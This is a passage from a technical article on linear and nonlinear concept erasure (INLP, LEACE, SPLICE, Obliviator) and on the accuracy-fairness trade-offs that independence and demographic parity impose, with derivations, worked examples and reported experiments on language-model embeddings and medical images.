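Other directions usually still predict A, so the method trains a new classifier on the result and repeats the step.

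In a small example from Belrose and colleagues' appendix, X₁ and A are independent, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and X₂ = X₁ + A. Since X₂ − X₁ equals A, INLP deletes that direction first. This leaves X₁ + X₂ = 2X₁ + A, from which a linear classifier can still guess A correctly 75% of the time. The next round deletes that direction too, and nothing remains, even though X₁ alone contains no information about A.

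INLP can also delete more dimensions than necessary from real embeddings. When Belrose and colleagues used it to remove part-of-speech information from the language model BERT, 20 rounds deleted 360 dimensions, and a classifier could still predict part of speech better than by always guessing the most common one. Mean projection deletes only the direction between the two groups' mean embeddings. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022), one such projection was about as effective as 35 rounds of INLP at preventing linear classifiers from predicting gender, and it disturbed the rest of the space less.

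Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) also needs just one step. Let μ be the mean of X, Σ its covariance matrix, and Σ_XA the vector of covariances between the features and A. The whitening matrix W = (Σ^{1/2})⁺, where ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse, gives the features unit variance and removes their correlations. With P for the orthogonal projection onto the direction WΣ_XA, the formula is

R = X − W⁺PW(X − μ).

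For a single attribute this amounts to an ordinary regression. If Â is the best linear guess of A from X, then

R = X − (Cov(X, Â) / Var(Â)) (Â − E[Â]),

so LEACE subtracts from every feature the part that Â predicts. In the example, Â is A itself and R is (X₁, X₁), while mean projection gives (X₁, 0). The mean squared change to the embedding is 1 for LEACE and 2 for mean projection. Belrose and colleagues prove that no other linear edit that removes the covariance with A changes the embedding less.

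After LEACE, both groups have the same mean embedding. The paper proves that this is equivalent to linear guardedness, which means that no linear predictor of A has a lower expected loss than the best constant predictor, for any convex loss. Equal means imply guardedness because, under a convex loss, a group's average loss is at least the loss at its average prediction. A linear predictor's average prediction is its prediction at the mean embedding, which is the same for both groups, so always predicting that value gives an expected loss that is no higher.

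LEACE's guarantee covers logistic and squared loss, but not the error rate, which is not convex. In the earlier example, women scored 0.4 or 0.6 and men scored 0.2 or 0.8. The group means were equal, yet guessing "man" for scores above 0.7 and "woman" otherwise is right for 75% of people. For the same reason, LEACE equalizes the groups' average linear scores but not necessarily their selection rates at a threshold. It is also exact only on the data used to fit it.

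### What erasure costs a correlated target

Let u_Y = WΣ_XY and u_A = WΣ_XA be the directions of Y and A after whitening, and θ the angle between them. The best linear prediction of Y from X has variance ‖u_Y‖². LEACE deletes the direction u_A, so a linear model can use only the part of u_Y perpendicular to it, and the variance of its prediction falls to ‖u_Y‖² sin² θ. The share of linearly explained variance lost is

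cos² θ = (u_Yᵀu_A)² / (‖u_Y‖² ‖u_A‖²) = Corr(Ŷ, Â)²,

where Ŷ is the best linear prediction of Y. Undoing the whitening does not change this share, because a linear model can reverse that step.

The previous section's cosine formula required uncorrelated features on a common scale, but whitening removes that requirement. If Y = X₂ in the small example, then Ŷ = X₁ + A and Â = A. Their squared correlation is ½, so deleting group information removes half the variance of Ŷ and leaves the half that comes from X₁. Without whitening, applying the formula to the covariance vectors (1, 2) and (0, 1) would wrongly give a loss of 80%.

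The loss of accuracy from erasure depends on the correlation between the predictions Ŷ and Â, which can be far higher than the correlation between Y and A. In the working-hours example, Y and A have a correlation of only 0.22, but Ŷ and Â are perfectly correlated because hours were the only feature, so erasure removes everything. The loss is smaller when the embedding contains separate evidence about Y. If the embedding determines both Y and A exactly, the loss is Corr(Y, A)², or about 5% in this example.

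### Oblique projections and classifiers that stay fixed

Mean projection and LEACE both delete the direction Σ_XA. Mean projection moves each vector onto the remaining subspace at a right angle (an orthogonal projection), while LEACE generally moves it at another angle (an oblique projection). *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) proves that if two projections delete the same direction, a linear model retrained without regularization makes the same predictions after either one. In the example, (X₁, 0) and (X₁, X₁) both contain only X₁.

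An oblique projection can keep more target information than an orthogonal one for a classifier that stays fixed, or for one retrained with a penalty on large weights. Suppose the target is Y = X₂ and an existing predictor outputs X₂. After the orthogonal projection it always outputs zero, but after LEACE it outputs X₁, which explains half the variance of Y.

SPLICE, introduced by Holstege and colleagues and later renamed SPLINCE, deletes Σ_XA and also keeps the covariance between the embedding and Y unchanged. This is impossible if Y and A have the same direction after whitening. In the example, SPLICE gives (X₁, 2X₁). The fixed predictor keeps its covariance with Y, but its mean squared error is 2, twice that of LEACE and no better than always predicting zero. SPLICE keeps the covariance by enlarging what remains, so it does not recover any lost information.

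Holstege and colleagues tested fixed classifiers on Llama language models that completed sentences about professions. They aimed to remove stereotypes (plumbers are men) and keep facts (a waitress is a woman). The table shows the factor by which the odds of "he" over "she" multiplied when a profession's stereotype score or factual score rose by one unit. A factor of 1 means the score had no influence.

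| Model | Stereotype, original | Stereotype, LEACE | Stereotype, SPLICE | Fact, original | Fact, LEACE | Fact, SPLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.59 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 15.71 | 12.14 | 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | 3.84 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 20.20 | 16.32 | 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.98 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 19.02 | 7.68 | 13.43 |

Both methods removed nearly all of the influence of stereotypes, and SPLICE kept more of the factual influence. In the two Llama 2 models, the factual influence rose above its original level, which is consistent with the increase in the small example.

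The team also retrained regularized classifiers to recognize professors' biographies after erasing gender, and toxic comments after erasing language. They made Y and A increasingly correlated in the training data but kept them uncorrelated in the test data. SPLICE's accuracy advantage over LEACE grew as the training correlation increased. This design suits a correlation that exists only in the training sample, but it does not measure how much accuracy is lost when Y and A are also correlated among the people the model will be used on. In that case, the average linear score must still be the same in both groups, whichever projection produced R.

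### An experiment with a 77-point base-rate gap

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured that loss on 19,237 chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital. Y is a collapsed lung, and A is the presence of a chest tube, which indicates earlier treatment. A collapsed lung appears in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without. The embeddings came from RAD-DINO, a network trained on chest X-rays. The results are AUCs on test data, where 0.5 is chance.

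| Measure | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model predicting Y | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Small neural network predicting Y | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| The linear model's Y score used to rank A | 0.909 | 0.569 | 0.835 |
| Classifier trained to predict A | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |

LEACE nearly removed the association between the linear model's score and the tube, but the model lost 43% of its advantage over chance. The small neural network lost little accuracy but kept most of the group difference, and its score still separated the tubes with an AUC of 0.880.

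Much of the linear loss follows from the base rates. Suppose that in both groups the average score is d higher for people with the outcome than for people without it. If m₁ and m₀ are the groups' average scores among people without the outcome, the overall group means are m₁ + π₁d and m₀ + π₀d. Making them equal requires

m₁ − m₀ = −(π₁ − π₀)d.

Patients with a tube must therefore score lower than patients with the same diagnosis and no tube, by 77% of the difference between sick and healthy patients' scores. In the experiment, the AUC for telling a collapsed lung with a tube from a healthy lung without one fell from 0.949 to 0.614. For collapsed lungs without a tube, it fell only from 0.886 to 0.808.

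He and colleagues prove that SPLINCE cannot avoid this conflict. When base rates differ, a linear score that has equal group means and still separates the outcomes must differ on average between the groups among people with the same outcome. Their alternative, TC-LEACE, removes only the group differences among people with the same outcome. It recovered most of the linear model's accuracy but gave up equal group means, so much about the tube can again be inferred from the score.

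Erasure reduces performance much less when the correlation is weaker. The team also erased facial attributes from embeddings of the CelebA photographs, using 85 pairs of attributes with base-rate gaps from 0 to 68 points. In the third of pairs with the largest gaps (23 points on average), comparisons between groups accounted for a loss of only 0.03 to 0.04 in the linear model's AUC.

### What nonlinear models recover

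Giving the groups equal means does not remove other differences between them. In the example with equal average scores, every woman's score is 0.1 away from 0.5 and every man's is 0.3 away, so a nonlinear classifier can identify everyone's sex from that distance. On CelebA after LEACE, linear classifiers predicted the erased attribute with an average AUC of 0.54 to 0.55, but small neural networks reached 0.86 to 0.90.

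Kernel methods map the embedding into a richer space and apply linear erasure there. Akbari and colleagues point out that this protects only against linear classifiers in that space. Their method, Obliviator, trains a series of encoders to reduce the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a kernel measure of dependence that, with suitable kernels, is zero only when R and A are independent. It also trains them to keep information about X and, where labels are available, about Y.

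*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) uses an autoencoder instead. The encoder turns X into R, and the decoder reconstructs X from R and A. The training objective is the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the HSIC between R and A. Because the decoder receives A separately, R does not need to contain it.

They tested the method on short biographies labelled with gender and one of 28 professions. With BERT embeddings, profession accuracy was about 74% when classifiers could guess gender only at roughly the chance rate of 56%. At similar gender accuracy, Obliviator's profession accuracy was 61% when it used profession labels and 56% when it did not. In a separate experiment, Belrose and colleagues measured 79.3% profession accuracy on unedited BERT embeddings of the same dataset. LEACE reduced this to 77.3% and cut the typical gap in true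 positive rates from 19.8 to 8.4 points. Retraining the profession classifier raised accuracy to 78.1% but widened the gap to 15.8 points.

### The limits of perfect erasure

Perfect erasure means that R is fully independent of A, so that no classifier of any kind can recover it. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives a bound on how much information about X can remain:

I(R; X) = I(R; X | A) ≤ H(X | A).

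The equality holds because R is computed from X alone and contains no information about A. If X determines A, the unavoidable loss is H(A), which is at most one bit for two groups. When the groups share no embeddings and their lists of probabilities are the same up to reordering, the paper shows how to reach the bound by merging each embedding from one group with an equally likely one from the other. If the lists differ, the best possible erasure is an open problem.

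However, this bound concerns X, and a lost bit may be the one that predicts Y. Suppose there are four equally common embeddings, one each for high-earning men, low-earning men, high-earning women and low-earning women. Merging the two high-earner embeddings and the two low-earner embeddings hides sex and preserves Y completely. Merging high-earning men with low-earning women, and low-earning men with high-earning women, also hides sex and keeps as much information about X, but it makes Y unpredictable.

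A similar argument limits the information about Y. If R is independent of A, then

I(R; Y) ≤ I(R; Y | A) ≤ I(X; Y | A) ≤ H(Y | A) = H(Y) − I(Y; A).

Even the best embedding with no information about A therefore lacks at least I(Y; A) of the information needed to determine Y. This minimum loss is about 5% of the entropy of Y for sex and income in the Adult dataset, and 23% for chest tubes and collapsed lungs.

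Simai and colleagues prove that their autoencoder reaches the bound on I(R; X) if it reconstructs X perfectly and R is independent of A. The proof assumes that X consists of A and other content that is independent of A. If the target Y is correlated with A, it cannot be a function of that other content alone, so R cannot determine Y even when both conditions hold.

Akbari and colleagues found that Obliviator lost less profession accuracy on embeddings from stronger language models. When it used profession labels and embeddings from DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model, the loss was mild even at complete erasure. They conclude that the trade-off reflects what the model has learned and not necessarily a real-world link between profession and the sensitive attribute. This is plausible for the part of the loss above I(Y; A), because better embeddings can reduce that part, but not for I(Y; A)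 itself.

In another test, they varied the correlation between tweets' sentiment and dialect. In one version, 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones were in African-American English. The trade-off worsened as the imbalance grew, which they attribute to biased estimates of HSIC. But the imbalance also raises I(Y; A) in the sample, so some of the extra loss would occur even with perfect estimates.

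Chance-level guesses by the classifiers in these experiments also don't prove independence, since a stronger classifier might still predict A. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that reliably blocking every nonlinear classifier without damaging the embedding requires detailed knowledge of how the data arose. They note that, in the worst case, an embedding could contain A in encrypted form.

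## The loss in explained variance that independence forces

Every method described so far loses some of the target's variance when it hides A. A better method might lose less, but *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning* (Zhao, Dan and colleagues, 2022) proves limits that no method can beat, however it is trained and however much data it has. For squared error, the limit depends only on the correlation ρ between Y and A.

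### A plane of two explained variances

Let s be the share of the target's variance that R explains, and c the share of the sensitive attribute's variance that R explains:

s = Var(E[Y | R]) / Var(Y) and c = Var(E[A | R]) / Var(A).

The lowest mean squared error for predicting Y from R is then (1 − s)Var(Y). Each representation is a point (s, c) in the unit square. Zhao and colleagues use the unscaled variances and call the result the information plane.

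Suppose for now that X determines both Y and A exactly. A constant R explains nothing and lies at the bottom left corner, (0, 0). Setting R = X keeps everything and gives the top right corner, (1, 1). The top left corner, (0, 1), is of no use here because R would explain all of A and none of Y. The goal is the bottom right corner, (1, 0), where R explains all of Y and none of A, but no representation can reach it when Y and A are correlated.

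The feasible region, the set of points that some representation can reach, is convex. Given two representations, we can flip a coin for each person to choose which one to use, and record the choice in R. The resulting point lies on the straight line between the two original points, at a position set by the odds of the coin. Since (0, 0) and (1, 1) are both feasible, so is every point on the diagonal between them. The remaining question is how far the region extends towards the bottom right.

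### The floor of ρ²

The law of total covariance splits the covariance of Y and A into a part between people with different values of R and a part among people with the same value:

Cov(Y, A) = Cov(E[Y | R], E[A | R]) + E[Cov(Y, A | R)].

If R explains none of A, E[A | R] is a constant and the first term is zero. All the covariance must then lie among people whom R does not distinguish, so Y has to vary among those people too. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits a covariance by the two variances, determines how much:

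Cov(Y, A)² ≤ E[Var(Y | R)] · E[Var(A | R)].

The last factor is all of Var(A), because R explains none of it. Dividing by Var(A) gives

E[Var(Y | R)] ≥ Cov(Y, A)² / Var(A) = ρ² Var(Y).

If predictions must be independent of the sensitive attribute A, the share s of the target's variance that they explain is at most 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between A and the target Y. The lost share is at least ρ², which is the share of Var(Y) that a linear regression of Y on A would explain.

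With two groups, the lower bound ρ² Var(Y) is the between-group variance p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀)², and it can be derived more directly. A predictor that is independent of A has the same average prediction m in both groups. Its mean squared error in group a is at least (μₐ − m)², and the population average of these two bounds is smallest when m is the overall mean, where it equals the between-group variance. In the earlier example with mean incomes of $60,000 and $40,000, group membership accounted for a fifth of the variance, so a predictor independent of group must leave at least that fifth unexplained. Since m must also be at least $10,000 away from one of the two means, at least one group has a root mean squared error of $10,000 or more. *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression* (2021) also uses the difference in group means to show that a predictor satisfying demographic parity must have a large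 error in at least one group.

The mirror result concerns a representation that keeps all of Y. Then Y does not vary among people with the same R, and the second term of the covariance formula is zero. The first term becomes Cov(Y, E[A | R]), which cannot exceed the product of the standard deviations of Y and E[A | R]. Therefore

Var(E[A | R]) ≥ Cov(Y, A)² / Var(Y) = ρ² Var(A).

If R determines Y exactly, it also explains at least a share ρ² of the variance of A, because regressing A on Y explains that much. The two results give the points (1 − ρ², 0) on the bottom edge of the square and (1, ρ²) on the right edge.

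### Between the two extremes

Most users would accept a representation that reveals a little about A. The same covariance formula covers this case. Take ρ as positive (if it is negative, reverse the coding of A), divide the formula by the standard deviations of Y and A, and apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to both terms. The result is

ρ ≤ √(sc) + √((1 − s)(1 − c)).

Angles make this easier to solve. Let φ, γ and δ be the angles between 0° and 90° with sin φ = ρ, sin γ = √c and sin δ = √(1 − s). The right-hand side is then sin(γ + δ), so for c up to ρ² the inequality says that γ + δ must be at least φ. The correlation between Y and A creates an angle φ, which can be covered by revealing A (γ), by losing part of Y (δ), or by some of each. The smallest possible loss is sin²(φ − γ), and the retained share of the target's variance is at most

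s ≤ cos²(φ − γ) = (√((1 − ρ²)(1 − c)) + ρ√c)².

Zhao and colleagues publish the bound in a longer form, with α for c:

2ρ√((1 − ρ²)α(1 − α)) + 1 − α − ρ² + 2αρ².

Expanding the square gives the same expression. Its first term comes from the cross product, and the rest comes from (1 − ρ²)(1 − c) + ρ²c. The bound is 1 − ρ² at c = 0 and 1 at c = ρ², beyond which it no longer restricts s.

The expression inside the square also appears in a general bound on correlations. If one variable has correlation a with a second, and the second has correlation b with a third, then the correlation between the first and third is at most ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)). Here the variables are Y, A and R, in that order, with a = ρ and b = √c. The blog post *when is correlation transitive* proves the bound by treating variables as arrows whose correlation is the cosine of the angle between them. A reader notes in a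 comment there that the bound is the triangle inequality for angles, by which the angle between two arrows is at least the difference between their angles to a third.

### A correlation of 0.5

Suppose Y and A are jointly normal, each with mean 0 and variance 1, their correlation is 0.5, and X determines both. Then φ is 30°, and for every c, some weighted sum of Y and A reaches the bound. The last column of the table gives the loss when a lottery assigns R = Y to some people and R = Y − 0.5A to the rest.

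| Share of A's variance revealed, c | Best representation | Remaining angle, φ − γ | Share of Y's variance lost | Loss with a lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Y − 0.50A | 30.0° | 25.0% | 25% |
| 1% | Y − 0.41A | 24.3° | 16.9% | 24% |
| 5% | Y − 0.30A | 17.1° | 8.6% | 20% |
| 20% | Y − 0.07A | 3.4° | 0.4% | 5% |
| 25% | Y | 0° | 0% | 0% |

Revealing just 1% of A's variance, out of the full 25%, recovers nearly a third of the lost explained variance. Going from 20% to 25% recovers less than half a percentage point.

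The first small relaxation of independence reduces the loss the most because c is the square of a correlation. At c = 0, R is at right angles to A. Turning R towards Y by 5.7° gives it a correlation of 0.1 with A, which explains only 0.1² = 1% of A's variance. The same turn removes nearly a fifth of the 30° angle between R and Y, and the loss falls quickly because it did not start near zero. On the plane, the frontier is an arc of an ellipse tangent to the bottom edge of the square, so near that edge a tiny rise in c allows a large move to the right.

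This shape has a consequence for training with a penalty. Zhao and colleagues derive the frontier by first bounding λ Var(E[A | R]) − Var(E[Y | R]) for each penalty λ. Adversarial training with squared loss minimizes the same quantity, apart from a constant. With both variances scaled to 1, their bound is

λc − s ≥ ½(λ − 1 − √((λ + 1)² − 4λρ²)).

For ρ = 0.5 and λ = 1, the best representation reveals 6.7% of A's variance and loses 6.7% of Y's. For λ = 10, it reveals 0.17% and loses 21.5%. No finite penalty brings c to zero in this example, because near c = 0 a small increase in c improves the prediction of Y by more than it adds to the penalty. A user who needs exact independence therefore has to impose it as a constraint, as LEACE does for linear predictors.

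### Features that do not determine Y and A

The assumption that X determines Y and A is called the noiseless assumption. The derivation above holds without it, but the bound can then be far too optimistic, because it allows R to keep variance that X does not explain.

We can repair the argument by replacing Y with its best prediction E[Y | X], and A with E[A | X]. R is computed from X alone, so E[Y | R] is the average of E[Y | X] among people with the same R, and likewise for A. The argument then applies to the two predictions. The shares s and c become shares of the variance that X explains, and ρ becomes the correlation between E[Y | X] and E[A | X]. Zhao and colleagues prove this version in their appendix. The printed statement of the mirror result omits the features' covariance matrix, but the proof gives the correct value, ρ² Var(E[A | X]). Their main proof assumes that the best predictions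 are weighted sums of transformed features, possibly infinitely many. A second proof in the appendix doesn't need this assumption, and neither does the covariance argument above.

In the working-hours example, where the two predictions are perfectly correlated, this change raises the minimum loss from 5% of the target's variance to 100% of the explained variance. The earlier formula for LEACE, Corr(Ŷ, Â)², has the same form but uses the best linear predictions instead of the best predictions of any kind.

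A problem from data privacy also shows how much depends on the features. *Estimation Efficiency Under Privacy Constraints* (Asoodeh, Diaz and colleagues, 2017) considers someone who wants to release Y while hiding a correlated private variable, here called A, and can only add normal noise to Y. When Y and A are jointly normal, the released data retain a share c/ρ² of the variance of Y. With ρ = 0.5 and c = 0.01, this is 4%, compared with 83% on the frontier in the table. The difference follows from the corrected bound. If Y is the only feature, the best prediction of A is a multiple of Y, so the predictions of A and Y have a correlation of 1. Subtracting A from Y is possible only if the features contain information about A beyond what Y reveals, so removing such features can increase the share of explained variance lost by hiding A.

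The distinction also matters when interpreting experiments. Zhao and colleagues compared four representations on records of 1,823 law students, with undergraduate grade average as Y and sex as A.

| Representation | Variance of Y explained (total about 0.041) | Variance of A explained (total 0.248) |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction of a linear regression | 0.014 | 0.008 |
| Learned linear representation | 0.013 | 0.008 |
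| Neural network | 0.022 | 0.012 |
| Neural network with adversarial training | 0.018 | 0.010 |

Here ρ² is about 0.03. All four representations reveal more than this share of A's variance, so the noiseless bound would allow them to explain all of Y's variance. They explain between a third and just over half of it. The team concludes that all four are far from the frontier, but grades depend on many factors missing from the records. Some of the distance is therefore due to noise that no representation could remove, so the distance is weaker evidence that a method can be improved.

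### When the bound can be reached

Zhao and colleagues prove that the floor, the mirror result and the whole frontier are exact when the transformed features are normally distributed. Their proof assumes that the covariance matrix of what R explains always has the same eigenvectors as the covariance matrix of the features, which is not generally true. The conclusion still holds, because one weighted sum of normal features is enough to reach any point on the frontier, as in the table.

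However, assuming a normal distribution excludes the most common case in fairness research, a sensitive attribute with two groups. The exactness theorem requires E[A | X] to be a weighted sum of normal variables, which is itself normal and therefore unbounded unless it is constant. With two groups, E[A | X] is a probability between 0 and 1, so the theorem applies only in the trivial case where X and A are independent. In other two-group cases, whether the floor can be reached depends on how the groups' outcomes are distributed.

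The loss can be as small as the between-group share of the variance if two groups' incomes have the same spread and shape around different means, and X determines both income and group. R can then be each person's income minus their group's mean, which is independent of the group and keeps all the within-group variance. In the example with means of $60,000 and $40,000, exactly a fifth of the variance is lost. If the spread or shape differs between groups, more is lost. For a predictor that sees A, the exact amount follows from the optimal predictor in *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters* (2020).

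Subtracting group means from the features has a similar effect in linear regression. If Y is a weighted sum of the features plus noise unrelated to them and to A, removing the part of each feature that A predicts lowers the share of variance that the regression explains by exactly ρ². *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2026) studies how the loss from this adjustment depends on the distance between the groups' feature distributions. Its theorem uses the true A, although the method is meant for an estimated A, and the paper leaves the additional error from estimating A to future work.

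For a yes-or-no target, the floor can be far below the true minimum error. In the first example, 40 of the 100 men and 20 of the 100 women earn over $50,000. If the features now determine both sex and income, R can hide sex by pairing each man with a woman and revealing only the type of pair. The best pairing has 20 pairs in which both are high earners, 60 in which neither is, and 20 in which only the man is. R determines income in the first 80 pairs. In the other 20, the best prediction is 0.5, with a squared error of 0.25. The overall error is 0.05, or 24% of the variance of 0.21, and no other representation independent of sex does better. The floor is only 0.01, or 5% of the variance. In general, the true minimum for two groups and a yes-or-no target is the floor divided by the base-rate gap, so the bound is least informative when the gap is small. The same paper treats such targets separately,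 with a bound on cross-entropy.

### Explaining none of A and being independent of it

The condition c = 0 means that E[A | R] is the same for every value of R. If A is binary, coded 0 and 1, E[A | R] is the probability that A = 1, which determines the distribution of A given R. In this case, c = 0 therefore implies that R and A are independent, so every predictor based on R satisfies demographic parity.

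For a continuous attribute such as age, c = 0 guarantees much less. Suppose ages are spread symmetrically around 45 and R is the distance from 45. Someone with R = 20 is equally likely to be 25 or 65, so the expected age is 45 whatever R is, and R explains none of the variance in age. But R still separates the middle-aged from the young and the old, so a lender could use it to reject the young and the old. If income depended only on R, its correlation with age would be zero and so would the floor, but a representation independent of age could explain none of the variance in income.

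Asoodeh and colleagues call the two requirements weak and strong estimation privacy. The weak version limits how well R predicts A itself, and the strong version limits how well R predicts every function of A, including the distance from 45. They prove that the strong version is equivalent to limiting the maximal correlation, which is the highest correlation between any function of R and any function of A. The maximal correlation is zero only if R and A are independent. *A Maximal Correlation Approach to Imposing Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) uses it as a fairness measure for continuous and discrete data, and *On Characterizing the Trade-off in Invariant Representation Learning* (2021) introduces another dependence measure to capture more than differences in the mean.

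Full independence also raises the floor. If R is independent of A, it explains none of any function of A, so the covariance argument works with any such function in place of A. The function most correlated with Y is E[Y | A], the average outcome at each value of A, and it gives

E[Var(Y | R)] ≥ Var(E[Y | A]).

This loss is the between-group variance from the law of total variance, here applied to an attribute with any number of values. It equals ρ² Var(Y) when A has two values or when the average of Y changes linearly with A. For jointly normal variables, the weak and strong requirements are equivalent, so the representation Y − 0.5A in the example is fully independent of A, and its 25% loss is the loss that full independence requires.

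## The most accurate equal-distribution predictor for a numerical target

The ρ² floor applies to every predictor that is independent of A, but often none reaches it. If the predictor may use A as well as X, the smallest possible loss under squared error is known exactly. *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters* and *Projection to Fairness in Statistical Learning* (Le Gouic, Loubes and Rigollet, 2020) independently derived this loss and the predictor that attains it.

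Without a fairness constraint, the best predictor is f*(X, A) = E[Y | X, A]. The best predictor under demographic parity ranks people within their own group by f* and gives the same prediction to everyone with the same rank. Let Fₐ(t) be the share of group a whose f* is at most t, Qₐ(u) the value of f* at rank u in group a, and pₐ the group's share of the population. Then

f₀(x, a) = Σ_b p_b Q_b(Fₐ(f*(x, a))).

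The inner part, Fₐ(f*(x, a)), is the person's rank. The sum averages f*'s predictions for the people at that rank in each group.

Suppose that f* predicts hourly wages in dollars for two groups of equal size, and its predictions follow N(10, 2²) for women and N(14, 3²) for men. A woman with a prediction of $12 is one standard deviation above the women's mean, at the 84th percentile. A man at the same percentile among men has a prediction of $17. Under f₀ both get $14.50. The new predictions follow N(12, 2.5²) in both groups.

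The order of people within each group stays the same, but the order across groups can reverse. A woman's prediction rises from $13 to $15.75, while a man's falls from $14 to $12.

### Why no other predictor does better

Write r(f) = E[(f − f*)²] for the excess risk, the mean squared error that f adds to that of f*. Suppose f has the same distribution ν in every group. Within group a, f and f* pair each value from ν with a value from the distribution of f*. The squared W₂ distance is the smallest mean squared difference that any pairing can achieve, so the group's excess risk is at least its squared distance from ν. Averaging over the groups and choosing the best ν gives

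r(f) ≥ min over ν of Σₐ pₐ W₂²(νₐ, ν) = U(f*),

where νₐ is the distribution of f* in group a. The right-hand side is the unfairness measure U introduced earlier, applied to f*. The distribution that attains the minimum is the Wasserstein barycenter of the groups' distributions. At each rank, the number with the smallest weighted squared distance from the groups' values is their weighted mean, so the barycenter's value at rank u is Σₐ pₐQₐ(u). Pairing equal ranks attains the W₂ distance, so f₀ attains the bound. The price of demographic parity is therefore exactly the unfairness of the unconstrained predictor.

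The theorem assumes that f* has a density in each group, which rules out ties. If many people share one value of f*, their ranks are ambiguous, and a predictor may have to break ties at random.

The rank is also a representation R. It is uniform between 0 and 1 in both groups, so it is independent of A, and f₀ is E[Y | R]. In the wage example, f* has a variance of 10.5 and f₀ a variance of 6.25. The difference, 4.25, is the explained variance lost by requiring R to be independent of A. No other representation independent of A explains more of the variance of Y.

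### The part due to means and the part due to spreads

For two groups, with p the share of group 1, the price simplifies to

U(f*) = p(1 − p) W₂²(ν₁, ν₀) = p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀)² + p(1 − p) ∫ (Q̃₁(u) − Q̃₀(u))² du,

where Q̃ₐ(u) = Qₐ(u) − μₐ is the group's prediction at rank u measured from the group mean. For normal distributions the integral is the squared difference between the standard deviations. The wage example gives ¼ · 4² = 4 from the means and ¼ · 1² = 0.25 from the spreads.

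Better features can change the second term but not the first, which is the part of the increase in error due to group means. Because f* is the conditional mean of Y, its average within each group equals the average of Y there. The first term is therefore the between-group variance of Y, which is the ρ² floor.

Le Gouic and colleagues prove a more general version of the theorem, for any constraint that depends only on the groups' prediction distributions. Weak parity, which requires only equal mean predictions, is one such constraint. In the example, the most accurate way to satisfy it is to add $2 to every woman's prediction and subtract $2 from every man's, which raises the mean squared error by exactly 4.

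Group sizes affect both how much accuracy is lost and which group loses it. If women made up a tenth of the population, the overall mean squared adjustment would fall from 4.25 to 1.53, but it would be 13.8 for women and 0.17 for men. A small overall loss of accuracy can therefore include a large loss for a minority. Chzhen and Schreuder (2020), in *A Minimax Framework for Quantifying Risk-Fairness Trade-off in Regression*, point out that the weights pₐ need not be the population shares. Equal weights move both groups towards a midpoint, and weights inversely proportional to group size move the majority towards the minority. Population weights keep the overall average prediction the same, so an employer who set wages this way would have the same total wage bill.

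### Correcting an existing model

The formula leads to a method that adjusts the outputs of a trained model f̂ without retraining it. The method also needs a sample of people from each group, but not their outcomes.

1. Compute f̂ for everyone in the sample, and add a tiny random number to each prediction to break ties.
2. Split each group's predictions into two halves and sort both.
3. For a new person, find the rank of their prediction in the first half of their own group's list.
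4. Look up the prediction at that rank in the second half of every group's list.
5. Average these values, weighted by group size.

For any model and any data distribution, the expected largest gap between two groups at any threshold is at most 6/√(N + 1), where N is the size of the smaller group's sample. This upper bound is about 6 percentage points for 10,000 people but about 60 points for 100, so the guarantee is weak for small groups. A separate theorem shows that the adjusted model approaches f₀ if f̂ approaches f*. The theorem assumes that the density of f* has a positive lower bound, which is false even for a normal distribution, but the experiments suggest that the method works without this assumption.

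One of the five datasets in those experiments, Communities and Crime, covers 1,994 US communities, and the task is to predict the rate of violent crime on a scale from 0 to 1. The groups are 970 communities with a larger share of Black residents and 1,024 with a smaller share, and their mean crime rates are 0.35 and 0.13. Adjusting a random forest cut the largest gap between the groups at any threshold from 45 points to 8 and raised the mean squared error from 0.020 to 0.033. The between-group variance computed from the two means is 0.012, nearly equal to the 0.013 increase in error. The mean squared errors have standard deviations of 0.002 and 0.003, so the match could be a coincidence, but most of the increase seems to come from the difference in means.

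*Fair Regression under Demographic Parity* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to other measures of error, including Huber loss, which is less sensitive to outliers, and pinball loss, which is used to predict quantiles.

### Keeping a fraction of the unfairness

Chzhen and Schreuder ask for the most accurate predictor that keeps at most a fraction α of the original unfairness, U(f) ≤ αU(f*). They call this requirement α-relative improvement. The solution mixes the two predictors:

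f_α = √α f* + (1 − √α) f₀.

Its unfairness is αU(f*), and its excess risk is

r(f_α) = (1 − √α)² U(f*).

The square roots appear because U and r are both squared distances. Moving each group's distribution part of the way to the barycenter leaves a fraction √α of the distance, and hence a fraction α of the squared distance. The triangle inequality shows that no predictor can do better:

√r(f) + √U(f) ≥ √U(f*).

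The last two columns of the table refer to the wage example.

| Share of unfairness kept, α | Share of the full price paid | Excess risk | Difference between mean predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0 | $4.00 |
| 75% | 1.8% | 0.08 | $3.46 |
| 50% | 8.6% | 0.36 | $2.83 |
| 25% | 25% | 1.06 | $2.00 |
| 10% | 47% | 1.99 | $1.26 |
| 1% | 81% | 3.44 | $0.40 |
| 0% | 100% | 4.25 | $0 |

At α = 0.25, women's predictions follow N(11, 2.25²) and men's N(13, 2.75²).

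Halving the unfairness U increases the error by only 8.6% as much as removing it entirely. But U is a squared quantity, so halving it still leaves 71% of the difference in mean predictions. If an employer invites everyone with a prediction above $12 to an interview, f* selects 16% of women and 75% of men, while the rule with α = 0.5 still selects 26% of women and 69% of men. Halving the difference in means requires α = 0.25, which increases the error by a quarter as much as removing the unfairness entirely.

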